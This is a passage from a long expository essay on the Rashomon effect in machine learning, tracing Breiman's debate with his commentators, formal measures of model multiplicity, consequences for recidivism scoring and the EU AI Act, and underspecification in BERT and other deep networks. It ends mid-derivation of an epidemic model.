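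The two variables were highly correlated, so either could replace the other. This explains why each was selected in fewer than half of the earlier bootstrap samples, since once one was selected, the other added little. An analyst who saw only the first model would conclude that variable 12 predicts survival, while one who saw only the second would name variable 17. Each forest had an error rate of 14.3 percent, so the two could have given opposite predictions for up to about 29 percent of the patients. Breiman did not report the actual share.

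His remedy was to combine many models instead of choosing one. He cited Arena and colleagues (2000), who bagged logistic regressions that predicted whether chemicals were toxic. Each regression used four of 15 variables, and the combination was more stable and significantly more accurate on a test set than a single four-variable model.

### Replies from four statisticians

The journal printed comments by four statisticians with the article. Emanuel Parzen agreed with Breiman about the multiplicity of models and attributed it to the inputs. When input variables depend on one another, he wrote, they can act as proxies, and regression models of different forms fit equally well. He wanted statisticians to test routinely whether their inputs are independent. Such a test would have helped the first clinic. In its records, fever and rash always occur together, so the staff could have learned without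 any laboratory results that they cannot tell the rules "fever" and "rash" apart.

Bradley Efron, who had analysed the hepatitis data with Diaconis, asked in what sense any of the variables was important. He reported that at least one of Breiman's pair, variables 12 and 17, had appeared in 60 percent of the bootstrap samples, against 59 percent for variable 19 alone. He also doubted that the new algorithms, some of which have more adjustable settings than there are data points, owed their success to the data alone, and thought some form of bias had to be "lurking somewhere inside the theory". Efron meant bias in the statistical sense of systematic error in the estimates, but his point resembles Mitchell's about the need for a bias. Breiman replied that importance still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition. He defended his measure because it detects both of two correlated variables,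 whereas deleting either one alone would barely change the accuracy.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported an instance of the Rashomon effect from his own work. Logistic regressions with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all did equally well on the test sample. He kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights, only one of them statistically significant, and named it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data.

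He also objected to Breiman's measure of importance. Hoadley claimed, in what he jokingly called the Ping-Pong theorem, that he and Breiman could each beat the other's best model once they knew its score. It would follow that if a model relies on some variable, an equally accurate model can be built without it, and the variable is unimportant to that second model. He based this claim on experience, not a proof. If it holds, a variable's importance describes one model and not the world, which is a problem for Breiman's own forests as well as for logistic regression.

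D. R. Cox, who invented a standard model for survival times, disagreed most. He accepted that an algorithm might be the better choice for predictions in conditions like those of the data, such as short-term economic forecasts. But much prediction, he wrote, is "under quite different conditions from the data". His examples were the future course of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in Britain and the effect on US cancer rates of doctors using 10 percent fewer X-rays. He argued that without some understanding of the underlying process, answers become more tentative as questions move further from the data. Breiman quoted this passage and agreed with it, but neither of them connected it with the Rashomon effect.

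Cox also suspected that bootstrap samples and cross-validation might give a "misleading illusion of stability". With many variables, a plane can often separate two groups of cases perfectly, but statisticians regard the position of such a plane as unreliable.

Hoadley came closest to testing models under changed conditions. He pointed out that a test sample is usually a random sample of the current population, and "things do change". The Fat Scorecard beat a more traditional, thinner scorecard on the original test and on samples from one, two and three years later. However, these two scorecards had not tied at the start, and Hoadley didn't report how the models with 27 to 36 characteristics, which had tied, compared in later years.

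Hoadley's company also prepared for change when it chose among accurate models. It replaced some core products every 18 to 24 months, damped the influence of individual characteristics, and required some characteristics to affect the score in only one direction. Hoadley proposed looking for accurate models in which no variable matters much more than the others, because any variable might change its meaning later. He was essentially using the choice that the Rashomon effect allows to pick a model that one change could not ruin. Breiman agreed that a model accurate in one context needs modification in another, and recommended collecting data in the new context. This is sound advice once the context has changed and labels are available, but it does not help anyone choose a model beforehand.

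### Must an accurate model be complicated?

Breiman also concluded from these experiments that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how 100 trees reached a vote. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then extracting information from the complicated model, as he had done with the hepatitis forest. Hoadley objected that Fair, Isaac's scorecards were accurate and easy to read, but Breiman thought they were an exception.

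Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Hoadley was right and that Breiman's first lesson undermines his second, because if very many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple. Her explanation begins with noise, meaning that cases with identical attributes can have different labels. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by moving to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models is about equally good. If models in the simpler class can closely approximate those in the complex one, then there is a good simple model near a good complex one.

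The argument holds only if the data are noisy and the simple class is flexible enough. Rudin accepts that it does not apply in the same way to recognising objects in photographs, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and large neural networks do far better than simple models. Her own evidence comes from noisy records. From 2007 she used repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. Complex methods such as boosting and support vector machines did not improve on logistic regression. Because the engineers could read the simpler model, they could point out problems in the data, which led to better predictions.

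Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. The risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, but a linear model can only make it rise or fall steadily. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so it can follow that pattern and still be readable. CART, the tree-building program from Breiman's 1984 book, chooses one split after another without optimising the tree as a whole, so its result may be worse than the best tree of the same size. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and she excuses Breiman for not having them.

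Breiman's results neither confirm nor refute Rudin's claim, because he never searched for the best simple model. On the hepatitis data, a logistic regression with variable 12 alone was wrong on 15.7 percent of patients, compared with 17.4 percent for a regression with all 19 variables. The forest was wrong on 12.3 percent, only about five fewer of the 155 patients than the one-variable regression. In a simulated problem from the bagging article, noise makes any method wrong on at least 14 percent of cases. A single CART tree was wrong on 29.1 percent and 50 bagged trees on 19.3 percent, so noise alone did not make a single tree as accurate as an ensemble. For Rudin's claim to hold there, some other readable model would have to be wrong on close to 19 percent.

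Rudin claims less for simplicity than Quinlan did. She argues that on noisy problems, people can usually find a simple model that predicts about as well as a complicated one. This doesn't settle which simple model to use, since all four of the first clinic's rules are short and they tie. But a doctor who can read the rule "fever" can at least ask what happens to patients who have a fever and no rash.

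## Measuring and listing all the good models, 2018 to 2026

Breiman never specified how close two error rates must be to count as equal, and he did not count the good models in any of his examples. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici made the idea exact in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which they circulated in 2018 and published in 2019. They used the name Rashomon set for all the models in a hypothesis class whose error exceeds that of a reference model by at most a chosen margin. For a class H, a reference model f₀ and a margin ε,

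Rashomon set = {f in H : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε}.

The reference is usually the best model in the class, but it can be any model the researcher fixes in advance, such as a scoring tool already in use.

### Six good rules for ten patients

Suppose the walk-in clinic has laboratory results for ten patients. Its program can choose among ten rules: "fever", "rash", "travel", the three pairs of these joined by "and", the three pairs joined by "or", and "at least two of the three".

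| Patient | Fever | Rash | Travel | Laboratory result | Best rule, "at least two" | Good rules that give the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | infected | infected | none |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | infected | infected | none |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | infected | infected | none |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | infected | infected | "rash"; "fever and rash" |
| 5 | yes | no | no | not infected | not infected | "fever"; "fever or rash" |
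| 6 | no | yes | no | infected | not infected | "rash"; "fever or rash"; "rash or travel" |
| 7 | no | no | yes | not infected | not infected | "rash or travel" |
| 8 | no | no | no | not infected | not infected | none |
| 9 | no | no | no | not infected | not infected | none |
| 10 | no | yes | no | not infected | not infected | "rash"; "fever or rash"; "rash or travel" |

The best rule is wrong only about patient 6. No rule can do better, because patients 6 and 10 have the same attributes but different results. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the Rashomon set also includes the five rules that make one more error: "fever", "rash", "fever and rash", "fever or rash" and "rash or travel". This gives it six members. The remaining four rules are wrong about three or four patients. With no margin the set would have one member, and with a margin of 20 points it would have eight.

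No formula sets the margin, but one reason to allow some is that measured accuracy is partly luck. Suppose two models are equally accurate in the long run but disagree on 17 percent of cases. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the gap between their measured error rates has a standard error of √(0.17/1000), or 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of one point is little evidence that either model is better. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, demonstrated this luck with artificial data. Half of the cases had labels as random as a coin flip, so no rule could be right about more than roughly 75 percent of new cases, but the best of the many thousands of decision trees they trained scored 78.2 percent on the test data.

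A margin can also be too wide. In a second experiment, on US survey data about employment, the best decision tree Frohnapfel and colleagues found was 77.6 percent accurate, and their 10-point margin also admitted trees with accuracy as low as 67.6 percent. Someone who had the best tree would have no reason to use one of the worst, so disagreements between them are weak evidence that a decision was arbitrary. Other studies from 2026 use margins ranging from a tenth of a point to a quarter of the best score. Widening the margin can only add models, so figures from studies with different margins are not comparable.

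The Rashomon set also depends on whose data is used to measure the error. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) consider hospitals or banks that train a model together without sharing their records. A model's average error across all participants can be within the margin while its error at one hospital is outside it. They therefore define one Rashomon set for the whole federation, one for each participant, and one for models that a required share of the participants would accept.

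### Which variables the good models need

Fisher and colleagues turned Breiman's shuffling measure of a variable's importance into a ratio for one model, and then looked for the smallest and largest ratio in the Rashomon set:

reliance(f, v) = (error of f when each case takes its value of v from another case) / (error of f)

model class reliance(v) = the range from the smallest to the largest reliance(f, v) among the good models.

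A reliance of 1 means that the model's error does not rise when it loses the variable. At the clinic, the rule "fever" ignores rash, so its reliance on rash is 1. If we give each patient the rash value of each of the other nine in turn, the error of the rule "rash" rises from 20 to 53.3 percent, a reliance of 2.7. The error of "at least two" rises from 10 to 32.2 percent, a reliance of 3.2. The other good rules fall in between, so the model class reliance for rash runs from 1 to 3.2. The range for fever is the same, and for travel it is 1 to 2.1.

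All three ranges begin at 1, so for each attribute, the clinic can find a good rule that ignores it. A variable's range would begin above 1 if every good model relied on it. Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to recidivism prediction, using COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret, as their example. They found that a model could predict well while relying on race and sex moderately or not at all. However, the ranges for single variables do not show whether a good model can ignore two variables at once. The clinic's only rule that ignores both fever and rash is "travel", which is wrong about four patients.

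If good models disagree about which variables matter, an analyst can pick the one whose explanation is most convenient. Researchers call this x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure how far a set of models allows it:

hackability = 1 − (largest share of good models that place the same variable among their k most important).

If every good model has income among its top variables, hackability is 0, because no analyst can find a good model in which income hardly matters. The study compared two programs that train and select models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with two possible labels. Under small margins, hackability was near zero for most data sets with AutoGluon and markedly higher with H2O, and the difference persisted as the margin grew. Part of the difference may come from how the study measured importance. It shuffled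 each variable's values for every AutoGluon model but used the weights for H2O's neural networks.

### How common good models are

Semenova, Rudin and Parr asked a different question in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, which they circulated in 2019 and published in 2022. They wanted to know, before searching, whether a simple model could be as good as a complicated one. Their measure is the share of the class that is good:

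Rashomon ratio = (number of models in the Rashomon set) / (number of models in the class).

At the clinic it is 6/10. For a class with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

A large ratio makes it more likely that a simple good model exists. Suppose 1 percent of a large class is good, and 500 of its members are simple. If those 500 were a random sample, the chance that none of them is good would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also require the simple class to contain close approximations to the models in the larger one. They suggest that if several very different learning methods reach about the same accuracy on a data set, the ratio is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile.

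The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. The earlier list of good trees for COMPAS held six times as many trees as distinct sets of predictions. Semenova and colleagues also defined a pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts models with identical predictions on the data as one. The two versions can lead to different conclusions. In the comparison of automated tools, Woźnica and colleagues found a higher Rashomon ratio for AutoGluon than for H2O, but similar pattern ratios, so many of AutoGluon's extra models made nearly the same predictions as others. Their model class was only the list of models that each program had trained, and they had to cap H2O at 20 models because it ran out of memory, so their ratios describe the programs more than the data.

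### Whose label depends on the choice

Neither measure identifies the people affected. For that, Marx and colleagues defined two others, which compare every good model f with the reference f₀ over n cases:

ambiguity = (number of cases that at least one good f labels differently from f₀) / n

discrepancy = (largest number of cases that any single good f labels differently from f₀) / n.

For each of patients 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 at the clinic, at least one good rule changes the label, so ambiguity is 5/10. The rules "rash", "fever or rash" and "rash or travel" each change three labels and no good rule changes more, so discrepancy is 3/10. This is the maximum possible, twice the best rule's error plus the margin.

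A program can compute ambiguity without listing all the good models. Marx and colleagues did this for linear classifiers. For each case, they had an optimisation program find the most accurate classifier that gives that case the other label. If this classifier is within the margin, the case is ambiguous. On the COMPAS records, with a margin of one point, their search for the most different classifier had found a discrepancy of 16.8 percent, which is the largest share of defendants whose labels could change if the best classifier were replaced by another within the margin. Ambiguity was 44 percent, which is the share of defendants who could have received the other label from at least one classifier within the margin.

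Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one model in a thousand labels them differently or the models split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio for each person, the share of good models that are in the minority, which runs from 0 to 0.5. They count the people whose ratio exceeds a threshold. In the clinic, the ratio is 1/6 for patient 7, because only "rash or travel" gives a different label, and 3/6 for patients 6 and 10. With a threshold of 0.4, only patients 6 and 10 are counted, so the clinic's figure falls from 50 to 20 percent.

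Another measure is the chance that two good models, picked at random, agree about a person. For the clinic's six rules, this chance averages 74 percent over the ten patients. The same set can therefore look fairly stable by this measure even though half of the patients are in doubt, so readers need to know which measure a study reports.

### Listing every good tree

Murphy and Pazzani's 1994 enumeration covered only trees with no training errors, on tiny tasks. TreeFARMS, the program Xin and colleagues presented in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), goes much further. It takes tables with yes-or-no attributes and returns every tree whose score is within a margin of the best. The score is the error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, and the penalty keeps the trees small.

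The program can search such a large space because it discards whole families of trees at once. Suppose there are 100 patients, each leaf adds 0.01 to a tree's score, the best score is 0.15 and the margin admits scores up to 0.17. One family of trees first tests travel and labels every traveller "infected", which is wrong for 14 patients. However these trees classify the other patients, they keep those 14 errors and have at least two leaves, so they score at least 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, which is within the margin. But if the remaining patients include three pairs like patients 6 and 10, with identical attributes and opposite results, any tree must get one of each pair wrong, which raises the lower limit to 0.19. The program can then drop the whole family without building any of its trees.

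The program also saves work by storing groups of patients instead of paths through the tree. Patients with fever and rash form the same group whether the tree tested fever or rash first, so the program solves the problem for that group once. It stores the result in a compact structure that a user can query or draw trees from. Because the set is complete, a user can calculate exactly the smallest and largest reliance on a variable among good trees of this kind. For example, a user can check whether any good small tree ignores race, instead of inferring it from a single tree. Xin and colleagues also show how to use this set to find the good trees under other measures of performance.

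The same reasoning applies to rule lists. These are read from the top until a rule fits, so later rules can't correct the errors of earlier ones, and a search can abandon a list as soon as its early errors exceed the limit. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, built on an existing program that finds the single best list. On the COMPAS data they listed all the good lists with at most three rules, several tens of thousands of them, in about 1,000 seconds. An earlier method that finds the best lists one at a time had found 40 when it reached its time limit of 6,000 seconds. The good lists varied widely in their predictions and in how fairly they treated different groups. For rule sets, where the order does not matter, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule-Set Models*, give methods for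 listing all the good sets, sampling them, or estimating their number.

### Sets too large to list

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a task. Researchers train many networks and keep the good ones, so which ones they find depends on what they vary between runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each of three tabular datasets and two image datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source varied, and added a pool in which all three varied.

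On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets and the most disagreement. For recordings of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points when the starting weights changed and 0.9 points when only dropout did. So changing the weights left fewer networks within the margin of the best, but those networks disagreed more often. The number of good networks is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Varying everything at once gave nearly the same results as varying the weights alone. When the starting weights differed, explanation methods tended to credit less similar variables, even among networks that gave a case the same label.

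Apicella and colleagues count a photograph as ambiguous if any two good networks in their pool classify it differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the networks were about 86 percent accurate, and up to roughly 50 percent of the photographs were ambiguous. Two networks that are each wrong on 14 percent of photographs can disagree on at most 28 percent, so the higher figure comes from pooling the disagreements of many networks. A larger pool would contain more pairs that disagree. The photographs were of the same kind as those in training, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had studied how equally accurate deep networks diverge on unfamiliar cases.

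Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying only the settings and seeds can hide conflicts between good models. In their artificial data, the good models should split evenly on half of the cases. But 10,000 trees trained on one fixed sample of 8,000 cases behaved alike even on those cases, so the measured conflict was far too low. Training 200 trees on bootstrap samples of 800 cases gave a measurement much closer to the true level. The employment data gave a similar result. Pools that vary only the seed are therefore likely to understate how many people have a doubtful label.

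### An outcome that depends on an arbitrary choice

Suppose a defendant learns that a model labelled her likely to reoffend, and that another model with the same accuracy would not have. The court cannot use accuracy to justify its choice of model. If somebody kept the first model that the software returned, her label depended on a random seed. She could not have known this, since neither she nor the staff who evaluate her usually see the scoring rule or the alternatives. Because the good models have similar total errors, the developer would publish about the same error figure whichever one the court used. This is true even if the models are as accurate as the data allow.

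Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already addresses individual cases. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their technical documentation must include the accuracy for "specific persons" on whom the system is intended to be used. They say that if good models split evenly on a person, the models cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are on average. They recommend that providers deliberately search for competing models and give the organisations that use a system a tool to compute conflict ratios for everyone it affects.

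The legal argument is weaker than the ethical one. The Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that accuracy figures for each age group or sex are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for selecting the individuals and that their recommendation goes beyond what it now requires of a system's users. They expected most of the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

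The number of people affected varies greatly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo worked with the regional justice department to write a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending to 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. They trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for 43 attributes, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They ran ten separate searches and collected 78 systems whose error was within one point of the lowest found and whose error rates had similarly small differences between groups.

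Two of these 78 systems, picked at random, gave the same label to a random person 91 percent of the time. If 78 models are each wrong on 35 percent of people, about the error rate of the systems from which the search began, their average agreement can be as low as about 54 percent, when their errors are spread as evenly as possible. These systems agreed more often because they mostly made the same mistakes, although they gave considerably different points to individual attributes. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the people, and most of the others had scores close to the cut-off.

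The 91 percent is an average over pairs, while the 44 percent ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found on COMPAS counts everyone whom any good classifier would label differently, so the two figures do not conflict. The 30 percent is the one to compare with the 44 percent, but it covers only 78 systems, whereas Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers. Singh and Castillo say that their pool cannot show whether some other good system would change a particular person's label. They suggest that their additional requirements, such as similar error rates for different groups, may have reduced disagreement, but they did not test this.

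### Room to choose a better model

A bank can say that accuracy requires its model to reject more applicants from one neighbourhood only if no equally accurate model treats the neighbourhoods more evenly. A large Rashomon set may contain a fairer model of this kind. Accuracy is also no reason to refuse an equally accurate model that people can read, or one that is consistent with what experts know. On this view, the harm comes from returning one model and concealing the rest, and the remedy is to search the set and give reasons for the choice.

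The Catalan study supports part of this. In Singh and Castillo's scoring systems, attributes that show progress in rehabilitation can only lower a person's predicted risk. The systems averaged 70.0 percent balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on those who did not. CatBoost, a much more complex method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi, reached 70.7 percent under the same kind of restriction. The readable scoring systems were therefore only 0.7 points less accurate, which agrees with Rudin's reply to Breiman that noisy problems usually have a good simple model.

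The evidence on fairness is more limited. On the training data, the false-positive rates of the ordinary scoring systems differed by 30.1 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Among people released in 2019, that gap was only 2.5 points, and the gap in the share of reoffenders missed was 5.9 points. A search for fairer systems brought the largest gap on the test data to about 5 points, so most of the apparent unfairness had disappeared without the search. A model may be fairer on one sample by chance, just as one of many models may be the most accurate by chance.

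Both readings can be right about the same set of models. An institution that is free to choose among them can choose for good reasons, but if it chooses without reasons, the choice is arbitrary. Even good reasons cannot remove the arbitrariness for every individual. All 78 Catalan systems met the same requirements for accuracy, readability and fairness, and they still disagreed about 30 percent of the people.

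### Settling the contested cases

For those people, Singh and Castillo propose applying the criminal-law rule that doubt should favour the accused. Each person receives the lowest risk score from any of the 78 systems, so the label is "will reoffend" only if all 78 systems give it.

| 1,881 people released in 2019 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
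| RisCanvi, as now used | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Scoring systems, average of ten | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score among 78 systems | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Only 29 percent of these people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would is right 71 percent of the time. Reoffenders made up about 55 percent of the training cases, because for the later years Singh and Castillo could include only people who had already reoffended. The systems therefore flagged too many people, and any rule that flags fewer would improve accuracy. Balanced accuracy hardly changed. The better argument for the rule is legal, but the rule misses almost twice as many reoffenders as a single system. Its results also depend on which systems the search finds, since adding a system to the pool can lower a person's minimum score but never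 raise it.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead change the models' predictions until they agree. They keep the best 25 of a mixed pool of models and find the pairs that differ most. For each pair, they take the validation cases, held back from training, on which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's. The model that did worse on those cases moves by

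shift = λ × (average label − its average prediction) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction of all models − its average prediction).

Suppose model A predicts an average infection risk of 70 percent for 40 such patients and model B predicts 40 percent. Of these patients, 45 percent were infected, and the average prediction of all 25 models is 50 percent. Model A is further off, so with λ = 0.5 the program shifts its predictions by 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × (−20) = −22.5 points, which lowers its average to 47.5 percent. The program keeps the change only if it reduces the error on these patients. It then applies the change to new patients on whom A and B differ in the same way, and moves on to other pairs of models.

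With this procedure, the share of COMPAS cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 5 points fell by 99.8 percent, while accuracy fell by 0.7 percent relative to simple averaging. On three other data sets, the share fell by 90.5 to 99.7 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. Two further techniques, correcting doubtful labels and correcting each model by its errors on similar cases, did little to reduce disagreement by themselves. After the procedure, it hardly matters which of the 25 models a court uses. But part of each shift is towards the average of these 25, so a different pool could produce a different prediction for the same person, and the models' agreement is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

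A person can also decide the contested cases. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, send a case to an expert if an ensemble's vote is close or if its members' predictions change when the input changes slightly. In their tests on language models, using an ensemble instead of a single model let fewer wrong predictions through but moderately increased the experts' workload. They also point out that a check based on disagreement misses cases where the models agree on a wrong answer.

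A conflict ratio requires no laboratory result, so a clinic could compute it for each new patient on arrival. But like the votes of a random forest, the ratio can flag a walk-in patient with a fever and no rash only if some of the models use rash in their predictions.

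## Underspecification in deep networks, 2019 to 2020

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) examined whether ordinary training produces models that disagree about unfamiliar cases. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, confirmed that the copies scored alike on held-out cases, and then tested them on cases that rarely appear in the training source.

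### One hundred runs of one language model

The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. For example, "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". McCoy and colleagues started with BERT, which had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text (pretraining). They added a small classifier and trained both parts further (fine-tuning) on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

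The 100 runs looked interchangeable on 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source, with accuracies from about 83.6 to 84.8 percent. All 100 were right about 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong about 526. On the remaining 2,763, or 28 percent, some runs were right and others wrong. Two runs disagreed on 6.9 percent of the pairs on average, though with error rates of about 16 percent each, they could have disagreed on as many as 32 percent.

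McCoy and Linzen had already helped to build another test, HANS, which contains sentence pairs that defeat tempting shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. The runs varied most on pairs for which this assumption is wrong:

| Type of pair | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
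|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
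| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five together | | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The task in HANS is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing would be right half the time. On the swapped pairs, one run was always wrong and another was right about 66 percent of the time, so they disagreed on at least 66 percent of the pairs. Their MNLI accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points.

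A run could also do better on these pairs just by predicting "does not follow" more often, but it would then do badly on the pairs with overlapping words where the second sentence does follow. The lowest accuracy on those pairs was 93 percent, so this can account for little of a 50-point gap. The better runs must have made some use of word order. Even so, the best of the 100 barely beat guessing over the five types, and none could handle the passive.

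McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many local minima, as it did for Breiman's small network. A network with weak inductive bias doesn't favor one of these minima over another, so the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one it reaches. They propose using either models with a stronger inductive bias or training sets that cover more features of language. Mitchell had made the case for bias in 1980, but they cite neither him nor Breiman. They also compare networks with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. McCoy and Linzen had approached the question through this puzzle in a 2018 study with Robert Frank.

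Later work supports the idea of separate minima. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that runs that did relatively well on word overlap lie in different basins from runs that failed. Basins are regions of weight settings with low error, separated by settings with higher error.

Similar experiments had already used artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Weber and two co-authors trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All 50 were right more than 99 percent of the time on familiar sequences, but on one set of unfamiliar sequences their accuracy ranged from almost 0 to over 90 percent. In the same year, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on a task that required combining simple steps, and only a small number generalised well. The researchers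 in these studies had deliberately excluded certain kinds of case from training, whereas the MNLI runs diverged even though nobody had designed that dataset to mislead a learner.

### Failures that every run shares and failures that vary

A year later, Alexander D'Amour and 39 colleagues studied this kind of divergence across images, language, medicine and genetics. They apply the term "underspecified" to the whole pipeline, which they describe in the 2022 journal version as the full procedure for training and validating a model.

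A Rashomon set includes good models that no training run would find. Underspecification concerns only the equally accurate models that a particular procedure could return, so it depends on the learner's inductive bias as well as the data. At the first clinic, a program that tests a single attribute and breaks ties at random returns "fever" on some runs and "rash" on others. Breaking ties by always taking the first suitable column in the table is just as arbitrary, but rerunning the program with new seeds would not reveal this.

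In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For instance, developers may want a skin-cancer classifier to ignore ink, but a pipeline that checks only held-out accuracy does not enforce this. They count data order and even hardware among the arbitrary choices that can determine how a model behaves.

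Ink marks on lesions in the training photographs can lead to two kinds of failure. If using the ink improves held-out accuracy, the failure is structural, because every well-trained model will rely on ink and do badly at a hospital where nobody marks lesions. If every marked lesion also has an irregular border, so that a model can use either clue and score the same, the failure is due to underspecification. Some runs will rely on ink and others on the border, and only the first group will fail at the new hospital.

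The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Training a model longer or more carefully on the same photographs can't fix a structural failure, because the mistake helps the model do well on them. In the underspecified case, the pipeline already produces some sound models, so developers only need a test that identifies them.

Repeated training helps to tell the two apart. If models with equal held-out scores behave very differently on a stress test, the held-out score does not determine that behaviour. Similar behaviour across runs is weaker evidence of a structural failure. All 100 BERT runs failed on the passive, which looks structural, but they started from the same pretrained weights and may have inherited the same weakness. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would make the runs differ even more. They also found that every run misclassified the same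 526 held-out pairs, and that in some of these the two sentences share many words although the second does not follow from the first. On those pairs the shortcut lowers held-out accuracy instead of raising it, which does not fit a purely structural failure.

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and measures performance in each group. A shifted test uses cases from a different source, such as a camera that took none of the training photographs. A contrastive test changes a detail that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the prediction changes. In each experiment they trained a group of models that differed only in small ways, usually the random seed, and confirmed that they performed almost equally well on held-out cases. They then compared how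 much the models varied on the stress test and on held-out cases.

### Two futures for the same epidemic

Their first example has only two adjustable numbers and no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, people who are infected, and people who no longer spread it. Let s be the share who can still catch it, i the share infected, β the transmission rate per day, and D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Then

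change in s per day = −β × s × i

change in i per day = β × s × i − i/D.

In the early weeks almost everyone can still catch the disease, so s is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Counts of infected people from those weeks reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For example, these two diseases start identically:

| | Shorter illness | Longer illness |
|---|---|---|
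| Transmission rate β | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Days infectious D | 5 | 10 |
| Early growth per day, β − 1/D | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| People one person infects at the start, β × D | 2.5 | 4 |
| Largest share infected at one time | 23% | 40% |
| Share infected by the end | 89% | 98% |

The peaks follow from the two equations. Dividing the second by the first gives the change in i for each change in s, which is −1 + 1/(βDs). It follows that i + s − ln(s)/(βD) keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the start s is 1 and i is almost 0, so this value is 1. Infections stop rising when each infected person infects exactly one other, which happens when s = 1/(βD). Substituting this gives

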